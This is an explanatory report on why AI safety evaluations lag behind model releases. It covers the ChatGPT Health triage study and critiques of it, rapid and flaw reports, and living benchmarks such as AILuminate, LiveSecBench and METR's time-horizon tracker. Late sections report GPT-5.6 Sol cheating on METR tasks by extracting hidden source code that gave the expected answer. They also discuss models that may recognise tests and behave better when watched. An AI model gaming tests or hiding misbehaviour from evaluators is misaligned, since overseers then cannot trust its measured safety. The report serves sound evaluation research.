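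That failure rate of 52% (33 of 64 answers) became the study's best-known result, but the answers concern only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each emergency came in two versions with 16 variants apiece. ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers (88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%), so the 52% average is not representative of either. For 64 independent answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The uncertainty about emergencies in general is much larger because the answers are near-repeats of two cases.

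A finding about suicide warnings depended less on such averages. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man said that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk.

### What the reviewers caught

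Three reviewers examined the paper in two rounds and found its main weaknesses despite the fast schedule. According to the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer noted that the study had only four emergency vignettes and asked for more tests of the crisis banner. The authors added five scenarios about suicidal thoughts and found that the banner appeared inconsistently. Across all seven scenarios, the banner did not appear in any variant of 10 of the 14 vignettes.

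The authors also added four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding these answers to the original 64 lowers the failure rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how the product handles emergencies in general, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers picked. But the reviewer was right to say in the second round that the product seemed to do better than the authors had first presented. The published abstract mentions both results but gives a percentage only for the failures.

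Another reviewer objected to the title, which then referred to under-triage in "consumer-facing artificial intelligence", although the researchers had tested only ChatGPT Health. The published title names the product. Review removed a claim about consumer AI in general in less than six weeks, but the press release's headline again refers broadly to "AI Medical Triage".

The reviewers also doubted that the vignettes resembled what patients would type, and one suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely and sorting the answers afterwards. The authors did not run this experiment and listed the forced-choice format as a limitation. That format became the main point of criticism after publication.

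### Criticism within weeks

In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera reported in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that they had tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own. For the asthma attack, they compared free-text answers with a forced choice of one letter. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 25 of 25 free-text answers, but chose the matching letter only 4 times out of 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recommended it in all 25 free-text answers, but never chose the matching letter. The two Claude models recommended the emergency department every time in both formats. The researchers concluded that the forced choice had caused the failure.

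This preprint also changed in a later version, for which the researchers used the original vignettes, tested six models, and kept the medical facts the same in every format. The table gives the share of answers on the four emergency vignettes that recommended less urgent care than the emergency department.

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Share rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
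| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 20.8% |

Here the models did worse with free text than with forced choice, the opposite of the March result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation generally restores performance, and the title now attributes the poor performance to the format and "not only" to the models' capability.

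The scoring is part of the explanation. Many free answers told the patient to get seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or symptoms returned. The language models that scored the answers had to assign each one a single level of urgency, and they assigned these "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician who checked 23 answers considered 20 safe. The clinician also disagreed with the original physicians' judgment that the asthma case, which accounts for most of the 52%, was clearly an emergency.

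The critics tested models through APIs because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they cannot show that the product would have done better in an ordinary conversation. But they show that the failure rate for the same illness can vary threefold with the format, so the 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in practice. The finding about the crisis banner is harder to dismiss, because the two versions differed only in the laboratory results.

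OpenAI welcomed independent research but replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse, a news site for health professionals. The critics' experiments give some support to the first objection, but regular updates do not show that the product now handles asthma attacks or suicidal thoughts differently.

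The company could not easily dismiss such a recent result as outdated. Critics of the Oxford trial could point to models that had replaced GPT-4o months before. The dispute over ChatGPT Health was mostly about whether the test was realistic. Other researchers could investigate that at once because Ramaswamy and colleagues had published all their prompts and answers.

In this case, publishing quickly seems to have led to missing experiments rather than careless review. The team used one prompt template, tested on three days and began with only two emergencies. Testing a second prompt format would have shown before publication how unstable the main percentage was. This would have taken little time, since software could have sent the prompts to comparable models, even if the team had to test the product itself by hand.

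### Rapid reports

Government institutes and specialised non-profits can be faster still, because they publish on their own websites. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in early August 2026 on runs it made from 25 to 28 July. On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation into a mid-July incident at OpenAI. The table compares these times with those of three academic studies.

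| Work | End of the test or incident | Results public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test report | 28 July 2026 | Early August 2026 | Two weeks at most |
| ChatGPT Health study | 11 January 2026 | 23 February 2026 | 43 days |
| METR's investigation | Mid-July 2026 | 26 August 2026 | About six weeks |
| Trial of laboratory skills by Hong and colleagues | August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | 180 days |
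| Repeat of the suicide questions by Cantor and colleagues | 11 March 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 212 days |

The last row is the most informative because Cantor and colleagues' prompt test took three days. If they had published as fast as *Nature Medicine* did, their results would have appeared in late April. The work in these rows was not equally demanding, since a trial with human participants needs more time for analysis and an investigation starts only after someone has noticed the incident.

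A rapid report usually lacks anonymous outside review. The organisation decides when the analysis is good enough, and readers have to judge it by the methods and data it releases. This is less of a problem for a simple observation, such as a model completing a task under stated conditions, than for a percentage that depends on scoring. The argument about ChatGPT Health shows that such percentages can change a lot even after formal review.

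The other difference is access. Ramaswamy and colleagues needed only an ordinary account, while outsiders investigating an incident inside a company need its internal records, which they see only if the company provides them. An organisation that depends on this cooperation can learn things that no university team could, but it has a reason to avoid offending the company. Its report should therefore state what the company provided, what was withheld, and whether the company could ask for changes to the text.

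### Flaw reports and interim updates

Some findings do not need a full paper. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed that outside researchers send developers structured flaw reports, like those security researchers write about software. A report states which system and version the researcher used, when the problem occurred, how to reproduce it and whom it might harm. They also asked developers to accept reports about many kinds of flaws, to protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and to share reports with other developers whose systems may have the same flaw.

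The missing crisis banner would have been well suited to a rapid report. The researchers could have sent OpenAI the two messages from the 27-year-old patient, with and without laboratory results, on the day they found the difference. OpenAI could have reproduced the fault without settling which level of urgency was correct. The 52% figure would not have suited such a report, because its meaning depends on the choice of illnesses, the answer format and the physicians' standard.

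A flaw report shows that a fault exists, not how often users encounter it. By giving the model version and date, it would supply details whose absence makes many published studies hard to repeat. But a report that goes only to the developer does not warn anyone else. If the developer fixes the fault and never publishes the report, later researchers cannot tell how the product behaved before the fix, which courts and doctors may need to know. A fixed publication date would give the developer time to act without letting it keep the finding secret.

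Policymakers face a further delay because they often rely on summaries of many studies. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts, appeared in full in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025. Such updates bring new evidence to policymakers months earlier than a yearly report would. But they review other people's research and do not retest the models, so a summary published in October can still describe a model from the previous year. Readers therefore need the model's name and test date as much as they do in a single study.

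### Access before launch

Even the fastest of these reports usually comes out after the public has started using the product. People had been using ChatGPT Health for 47 days when the first independent evaluation appeared. If evaluators test a model before its release and publish on launch day, its model age is zero, and the developer can still fix a serious fault before launch.

When evaluators get early access to a model, the developer may change the model, its system prompt or its safety filters after they test it but before launch. The evaluators would then publish results for a version that no customer ever used. They can address this by running a bridging test on the public product on launch day.

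The harder problem is that the developer controls who gets access, how long they have and which version they see. It may also ask for confidentiality, sometimes for good reasons, since details of a dangerous capability can help people misuse it. But if evaluators may publish only with the developer's consent, outsiders cannot tell whether their silence means that the test found nothing, that they ran out of time, or that the developer did not like the result.

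In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could examine internal incidents, systems that the company never releases and models still in training, so they would not have to wait for a product. They could also see whether staff followed the company's safety rules. Researchers who rely on consumer accounts cannot observe these things, whether they publish in preprints or journals.

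The evaluators' independence will depend on who selects and pays them, whether the company can end their access after a critical report, and what they may publish without its approval. A company could reasonably be allowed to remove details that would help an attacker, within a fixed period, but not to delete unwelcome conclusions. Evaluators who spend months in the same offices as the people they assess may also come to share their assumptions, even if the contract guarantees the evaluators' freedom.

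Researchers with ordinary accounts have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to embedded evaluators. Ramaswamy and colleagues could not fix the model version or change its settings, and they saw none of OpenAI's internal tests. But they asked nobody for permission and could publish every answer. If embedded evaluators released some of their test prompts at launch, outsiders could run them on the public product within days. A large difference between the results would show that something had changed or that one of the tests was wrong.

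## Living benchmarks that score each new model

Faster publication releases results sooner, but they still come from one round of tests. A living benchmark is a test whose operators keep running it, adding new models as they appear and replacing test items when needed. Readers could then look up the score of this month's chatbot instead of guessing from a study of last year's.

Safety tests with fixed prompts become less useful as models change. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, gives three reasons. Developers correct the faults that the prompts used to expose, the prompts leak into training data, and attackers find methods that the tests do not cover. A model can therefore do well on an old test and still be easy to misuse. Shi, Jing and colleagues write in *SafetyQuizzer* that many existing questions, especially in Chinese, are so direct that models easily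 refuse them.

### How a living benchmark works

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LiveSecBench*, describe the whole cycle for a Chinese-language safety benchmark. They start with prompts from community feedback and public incidents, and a language model identifies the harmful goal behind each one. Software then creates related goals by changing the scenario, the victim or the technical means, and disguises them, for example by presenting them as academic research or using coded language. It keeps a new prompt only if a target model gives the harmful answer, and people make a final check. Like the collection of medical mistakes described earlier, this filter can put the target model at a disadvantage against the others.

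Benchmark operators hide some or all of the test items so that developers cannot train on them. Li and colleagues keep all 852 questions secret. MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmark, publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 hidden for the official test.

The test procedure has to be the same for every model. In LiveSecBench, two models answer the same question, and a judge decides which answer is better. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

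E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the comparison, A's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K determines how much a single result counts. A model rated 200 points above its opponent has a 76% expected chance of winning (E_A = 0.76), so it gains 0.24K if it wins and drops 0.76K if it loses. Li and colleagues convert the final ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. A model's score can change when stronger or weaker opponents join, and a score of 80 does not mean that 80% of its answers were safe.

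Ranking 57 models required 23,005 comparisons. At a minute each, these would take a person almost ten weeks of full-time work, so the team used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. It agreed with people in 98.5% of 200 sampled comparisons. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 was also one of the ranked models, placing eighth. A random sample of 200 would include only about seven comparisons involving it, too few to show whether it favours its own answers.

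Operators of living benchmarks score new models as they come out and publish the results under a new version number. They also remove stale items. Li and colleagues, for example, drop a question when most mainstream models reliably pass it. Their December 2025 release is named v251215, after its date. Stanford NLP likewise keeps separate dated folders for versions of another benchmark, HELM Safety. Without a record of versions, readers cannot tell whether a score changed because of the model, the items or the procedure.

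### Four safety benchmarks

AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, tests for harmful answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. A set of language models judges the answers, and each system gets one of five grades. To earn "Excellent", a system must give harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. The other four grades depend on how the system compares with a reference made from the two safest small open-weight models. MLCommons states in *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* that it is a non-profit association that relies on sponsors.

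Because the scale is relative, a grade can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose the reference gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts and a chatbot to 2.4%. The chatbot fails 1.2 times as often as the reference, which earns a "Good". If MLCommons later adopted a safer reference that failed on 1% of prompts, the same chatbot would fail 2.4 times as often and get a "Fair".

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, combined five existing tests that cover risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and scored 24 models at launch. By version 1.17.0 the number had grown to 81, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, but two of the five tests have not kept up with the models. The lab classes both the 995 prompts described in *Anthropic Red Team* and the 100 described in its *SimpleSafetyTests*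 as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate good models from better ones.

Concordia AI, a China-based organisation, tracks models from 15 developers for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. It uses existing benchmarks to measure both what models can do and how well their safeguards work. According to its *10 key insights*, the highest risk index reached so far rose in one year by 31% for cyberattacks and by 50% for loss of control. Because these figures track a record high, they could not have shown a fall in risk. The indices for individual model families can show one, and those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax fell after early peaks in three of the four areas.

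| Benchmark | What it measures | Operator | Latest known update | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Harmful answers to single messages | MLCommons | No English results for 2025 models by September 2025 | 43 days for the October 2024 snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| HELM Safety | Harmful compliance, bias and unnecessary refusals | Stanford University | Version 1.17.0, after October 2025 | 3 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
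| LiveSecBench | Safety in Chinese, in five areas | Three Chinese universities and the company IntokenTech | 15 December 2025; next planned for March 2026 | At most 77 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Concordia AI's platform | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Concordia AI | Report for the third quarter of 2025 | Unknown |

Only MLCommons clearly states who pays. The other operators presumably use their own budgets or grants.

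The delays can be compared directly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released it on 29 September 2025, and the 2 October version of HELM included it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety. LiveSecBench's December release also included it, although Li and colleagues may have scored it in an earlier one. Both delays are far shorter than the median model age of 281 days in Iacono's collection of studies.

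A benchmark can launch with recent models and then fall behind new releases. MLCommons launched AILuminate on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), with grades for models only weeks old. In September 2025, a month after the release of GPT-5, the English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* still had GPT-4o as OpenAI's leading model and included no model newer than November 2024.

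These delay figures also exclude models that never get a score. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no HELM Safety results for GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max. MLCommons omitted systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA from its French results because the providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be left out. Developers that expect a bad grade have the most reason to opt out, so published grades may make the market look safer than it is.

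### Comparing scores after the items change

Replacing stale items keeps a test useful but makes its versions hard to compare. Suppose an old model fails 100 of a benchmark's 500 items, or 20%. The operators then replace half of the items, and a new model fails 50 of the 500, or 10%, so the failure rate seems to have halved.

On the 250 items that both versions contain, the old model fails 50 (20%) and the new one fails 45 (18%), an improvement of two points rather than ten. The new model must therefore have failed only 5 of the 250 replacement items (2%). Most of the apparent gain comes from these replacement items, which are probably much easier.

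The operators can check whether the replacement items are easier by running the old model on them. If it also fails about 2% of them, the items are easier. If it fails 20%, the new model has improved at whatever those items test. Once the developer retires the old model, nobody outside the company can run this check. Even the two-point gain may be due to chance, since its margin of error is about seven points if we treat the two results as independent. An item-by-item comparison could narrow the margin.

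Dropping easy items causes the opposite error. If the operators remove 200 items that every model passes, a model that failed 100 of 500 now fails 100 of 300. Its failure rate rises from 20% to 33% although its behaviour hasn't changed.

To keep results comparable across versions, operators can leave a core of items unchanged, run several older models on each new version, and publish scores on the shared items beside the overall scores. But this gives developers more time to learn the shared items, so operators need to keep them hidden and eventually retire them too.

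### METR's tracker and the cost of upkeep

METR's tracker of time horizons shows how a well-run living test can fall behind. The tracker measures capability, but METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting on its own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success to how long the task takes people, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

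Early on, some new models got a score almost immediately. METR added Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so METR probably had early access to the model. Gemini 3 Pro got its score 77 days after release.

The method works only if the model fails some tasks, because otherwise nothing limits the curve at the upper end. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

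METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its benchmark page on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model was still the latest entry on 2 September. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a score.

Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol difficult to measure, a problem that more long tasks would not have solved. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of these values reliable.

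Long tasks are also expensive to add. If METR wanted 20 new tasks of 40 hours each and paid three people to complete each one, it would need 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The total would be higher because some attempts fail, and METR averages only the successful ones.

The next known update came on 20 November 2026, 196 days after the May entry, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update added tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Software cannot easily score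 such work, so experts have to spend time on each new model.

METR had continued testing during the gap. In September, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that used five tasks over ten business days. But these results do not extend the old series because the tasks were different, and scores on different tasks cannot be compared directly.

Other operators have let their benchmarks lapse with less explanation. In mid-2025, Jeffrey Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks for his newsletter ChinAI. SuperCLUE-Safety had not added models since January 2024, although the same group updated its other benchmarks about once a week. The Flames page had not changed since December 2023. The third benchmark, from a government-affiliated institute, still appeared every quarter, but its first 2025 edition covered only hallucination. Ding thinks "abandoned" is probably too harsh, since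 he may have missed updates and developers can run some of the tests themselves. But a leaderboard last updated in 2023 omits current models, just as a journal article from that year does.

### Outdated answers

The answer key can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five widely used factual tests. One still listed China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would lose a point. The researchers picked out the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, and compared them with the answer keys. The last column of the table shows the outdated share of the entire test, which is the product of their two percentages.

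| Test | Released | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated among these | Outdated in the entire test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The often-quoted range of 24% to 64% therefore applies only to questions whose answers can go out of date, which are a small part of each test. The range is also uncertain, because a wrong answer from the web can make a correct answer key look outdated, and people who checked 105 of the web answers found that about 10% were wrong.

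The BoolQ figure conflicts with the paper's other results. The paper reports that 63.8% of the changeable answers were outdated and that GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of these questions. If both figures are right, the old key would mark a correct answer wrong on at least 63.8 + 77.8 − 100 = 41.6% of the questions, but the paper reports 17.1%. A language model decided whether answers matched, and inconsistent matching may explain the conflict.

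On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, GPT-4o mini lost marks because of an outdated answer key. It gave a current answer that the key marked wrong on 23.1% of the questions whose answers can change over time, or about 4.5% of the entire test. That is enough to reverse the order of two similar models. The figure may be too high, because GPT-4o mini also helped to extract the current answers. When Jiang and colleagues presented the work at a conference in March 2026, the newest models they had tested were 18 months old.

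Many safety items do not have this problem. For example, a model should refuse a request for help with a bomb in any year. But the correct response to questions about medical guidance, voting rules or crisis services can change, so operators need to give such items a review date. Some answer keys are wrong from the start. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found that 2% to 42% of the questions in widely used capability tests were invalid.

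### Training for the test and recognising it

Developers can train a model on a public test until it passes. The score is then misleading unless the model has also learned to handle similar requests that are not in the test. Hidden prompts can show whether it has. If a model fails 2% of AILuminate's practice prompts and 6% of equally difficult hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it too closely on the practice set.

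Hidden prompts are hard to keep secret because testing a closed model usually means sending them to the developer's servers. For open-weight models, METR tries to limit this risk by using only hosting companies that do not keep its private tasks. Li and colleagues do not publish their questions, but they offer developers detailed reports on their own models, which could help the developers fix real faults or merely raise their scores. Replacing some of the hidden items in each version of a benchmark limits the damage from such exposure.

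Good results on ordinary prompts are also weak evidence of how a model handles deliberate attacks. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades on AILuminate, but that every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks. MLCommons leaves the models' names out of its draft jailbreak benchmark, so the public cannot use the results to choose a safer model.

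A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user. Keeping the prompts secret does not prevent this, because a model can respond to the style of a prompt it has never seen. MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate's prompts are artificial. Operators could mix in messages from consenting real users and check whether failure rates differ between the two kinds. Until they do, a failure is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than a pass is that it is safe. METR made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was easy to see. If later models showed far less bad behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

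### Averages and test settings

Overall scores can conceal serious weaknesses. In the HELM Safety results of October 2025, xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84 out of 1 and GPT-5 averaged 0.98. But on HarmBench, the component that tests whether models help with harmful requests, Grok-4 scored 0.40 and GPT-5 scored 0.98. All six models in the comparison scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on the other four components, so averaging all five reduced the gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5 from 0.58 to 0.14.

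LiveSecBench's overall score also hides large differences between models. Its top three models are within 0.2 points of each other overall, but GPT-5 scored 98.6 on mental health and 75.0 on privacy, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70.0 and 96.0. Someone choosing a model for a counselling service would need the separate scores. Both benchmarks publish them, so the people who quote only the average are mainly at fault.

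Scores also depend on how operators run the model. Suppose a new model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks under the standard procedure, and 95% with its developer's own software for keeping track of long tasks. The 60% figure is the fair one to compare with other models' scores, if they were all tested the same way. The 95% figure is useful to customers who will have the same software.

The same applies to safety. AILuminate graded Mistral Large "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter on its output. Both grades are correct, but a company that installs the model without the filter should look at the first. Benchmark operators can compare models under one fixed setting and add results for the settings that ordinary users get. They also need to report any change in the fixed setting, or readers may mistake it for a change in the model.

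### Questions that need separate studies

Living benchmarks cannot replace studies of what people do with a model's answers. A living benchmark built on the Oxford trial's ten scenarios would have measured each new model's own accuracy, but not the much larger loss of accuracy when people used the models. Operators could repeat a trial with each major model, but they would need hundreds of new participants every time.

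Using language models to play users would be cheaper than recruiting people, and could extend benchmarks such as AILuminate, which uses only single messages, to longer conversations. But the Oxford team found that chatbots did far better with simulated patients than with real ones, so operators would first have to show that their simulated users predict what people do.

A benchmark also covers only the faults that somebody thought to include. LiveSecBench starts from reported incidents, and other operators choose categories in advance. The ChatGPT Health team varied the details of a case and found that normal laboratory results made a crisis banner disappear. Once researchers have described such a fault, operators can add it to their item pool and test later models for it.

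Finding out why a fault occurs takes separate experiments. A benchmark might have recorded that a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers, but Betley and colleagues needed control models to show that this depended on the user's apparent purpose in the training data. Outsiders also have to check the benchmarks, as Jiang and colleagues did with the factual tests, because benchmark operators have little reason to look for errors that would undermine years of published scores.

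Reviewers are trying to keep up with this research by continuously updating their reviews. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues, for example, are running a living review of studies on language models that help with systematic reviews. Like the updates to the International AI Safety Report, their review can bring new studies to readers sooner, but it does not retest the models.
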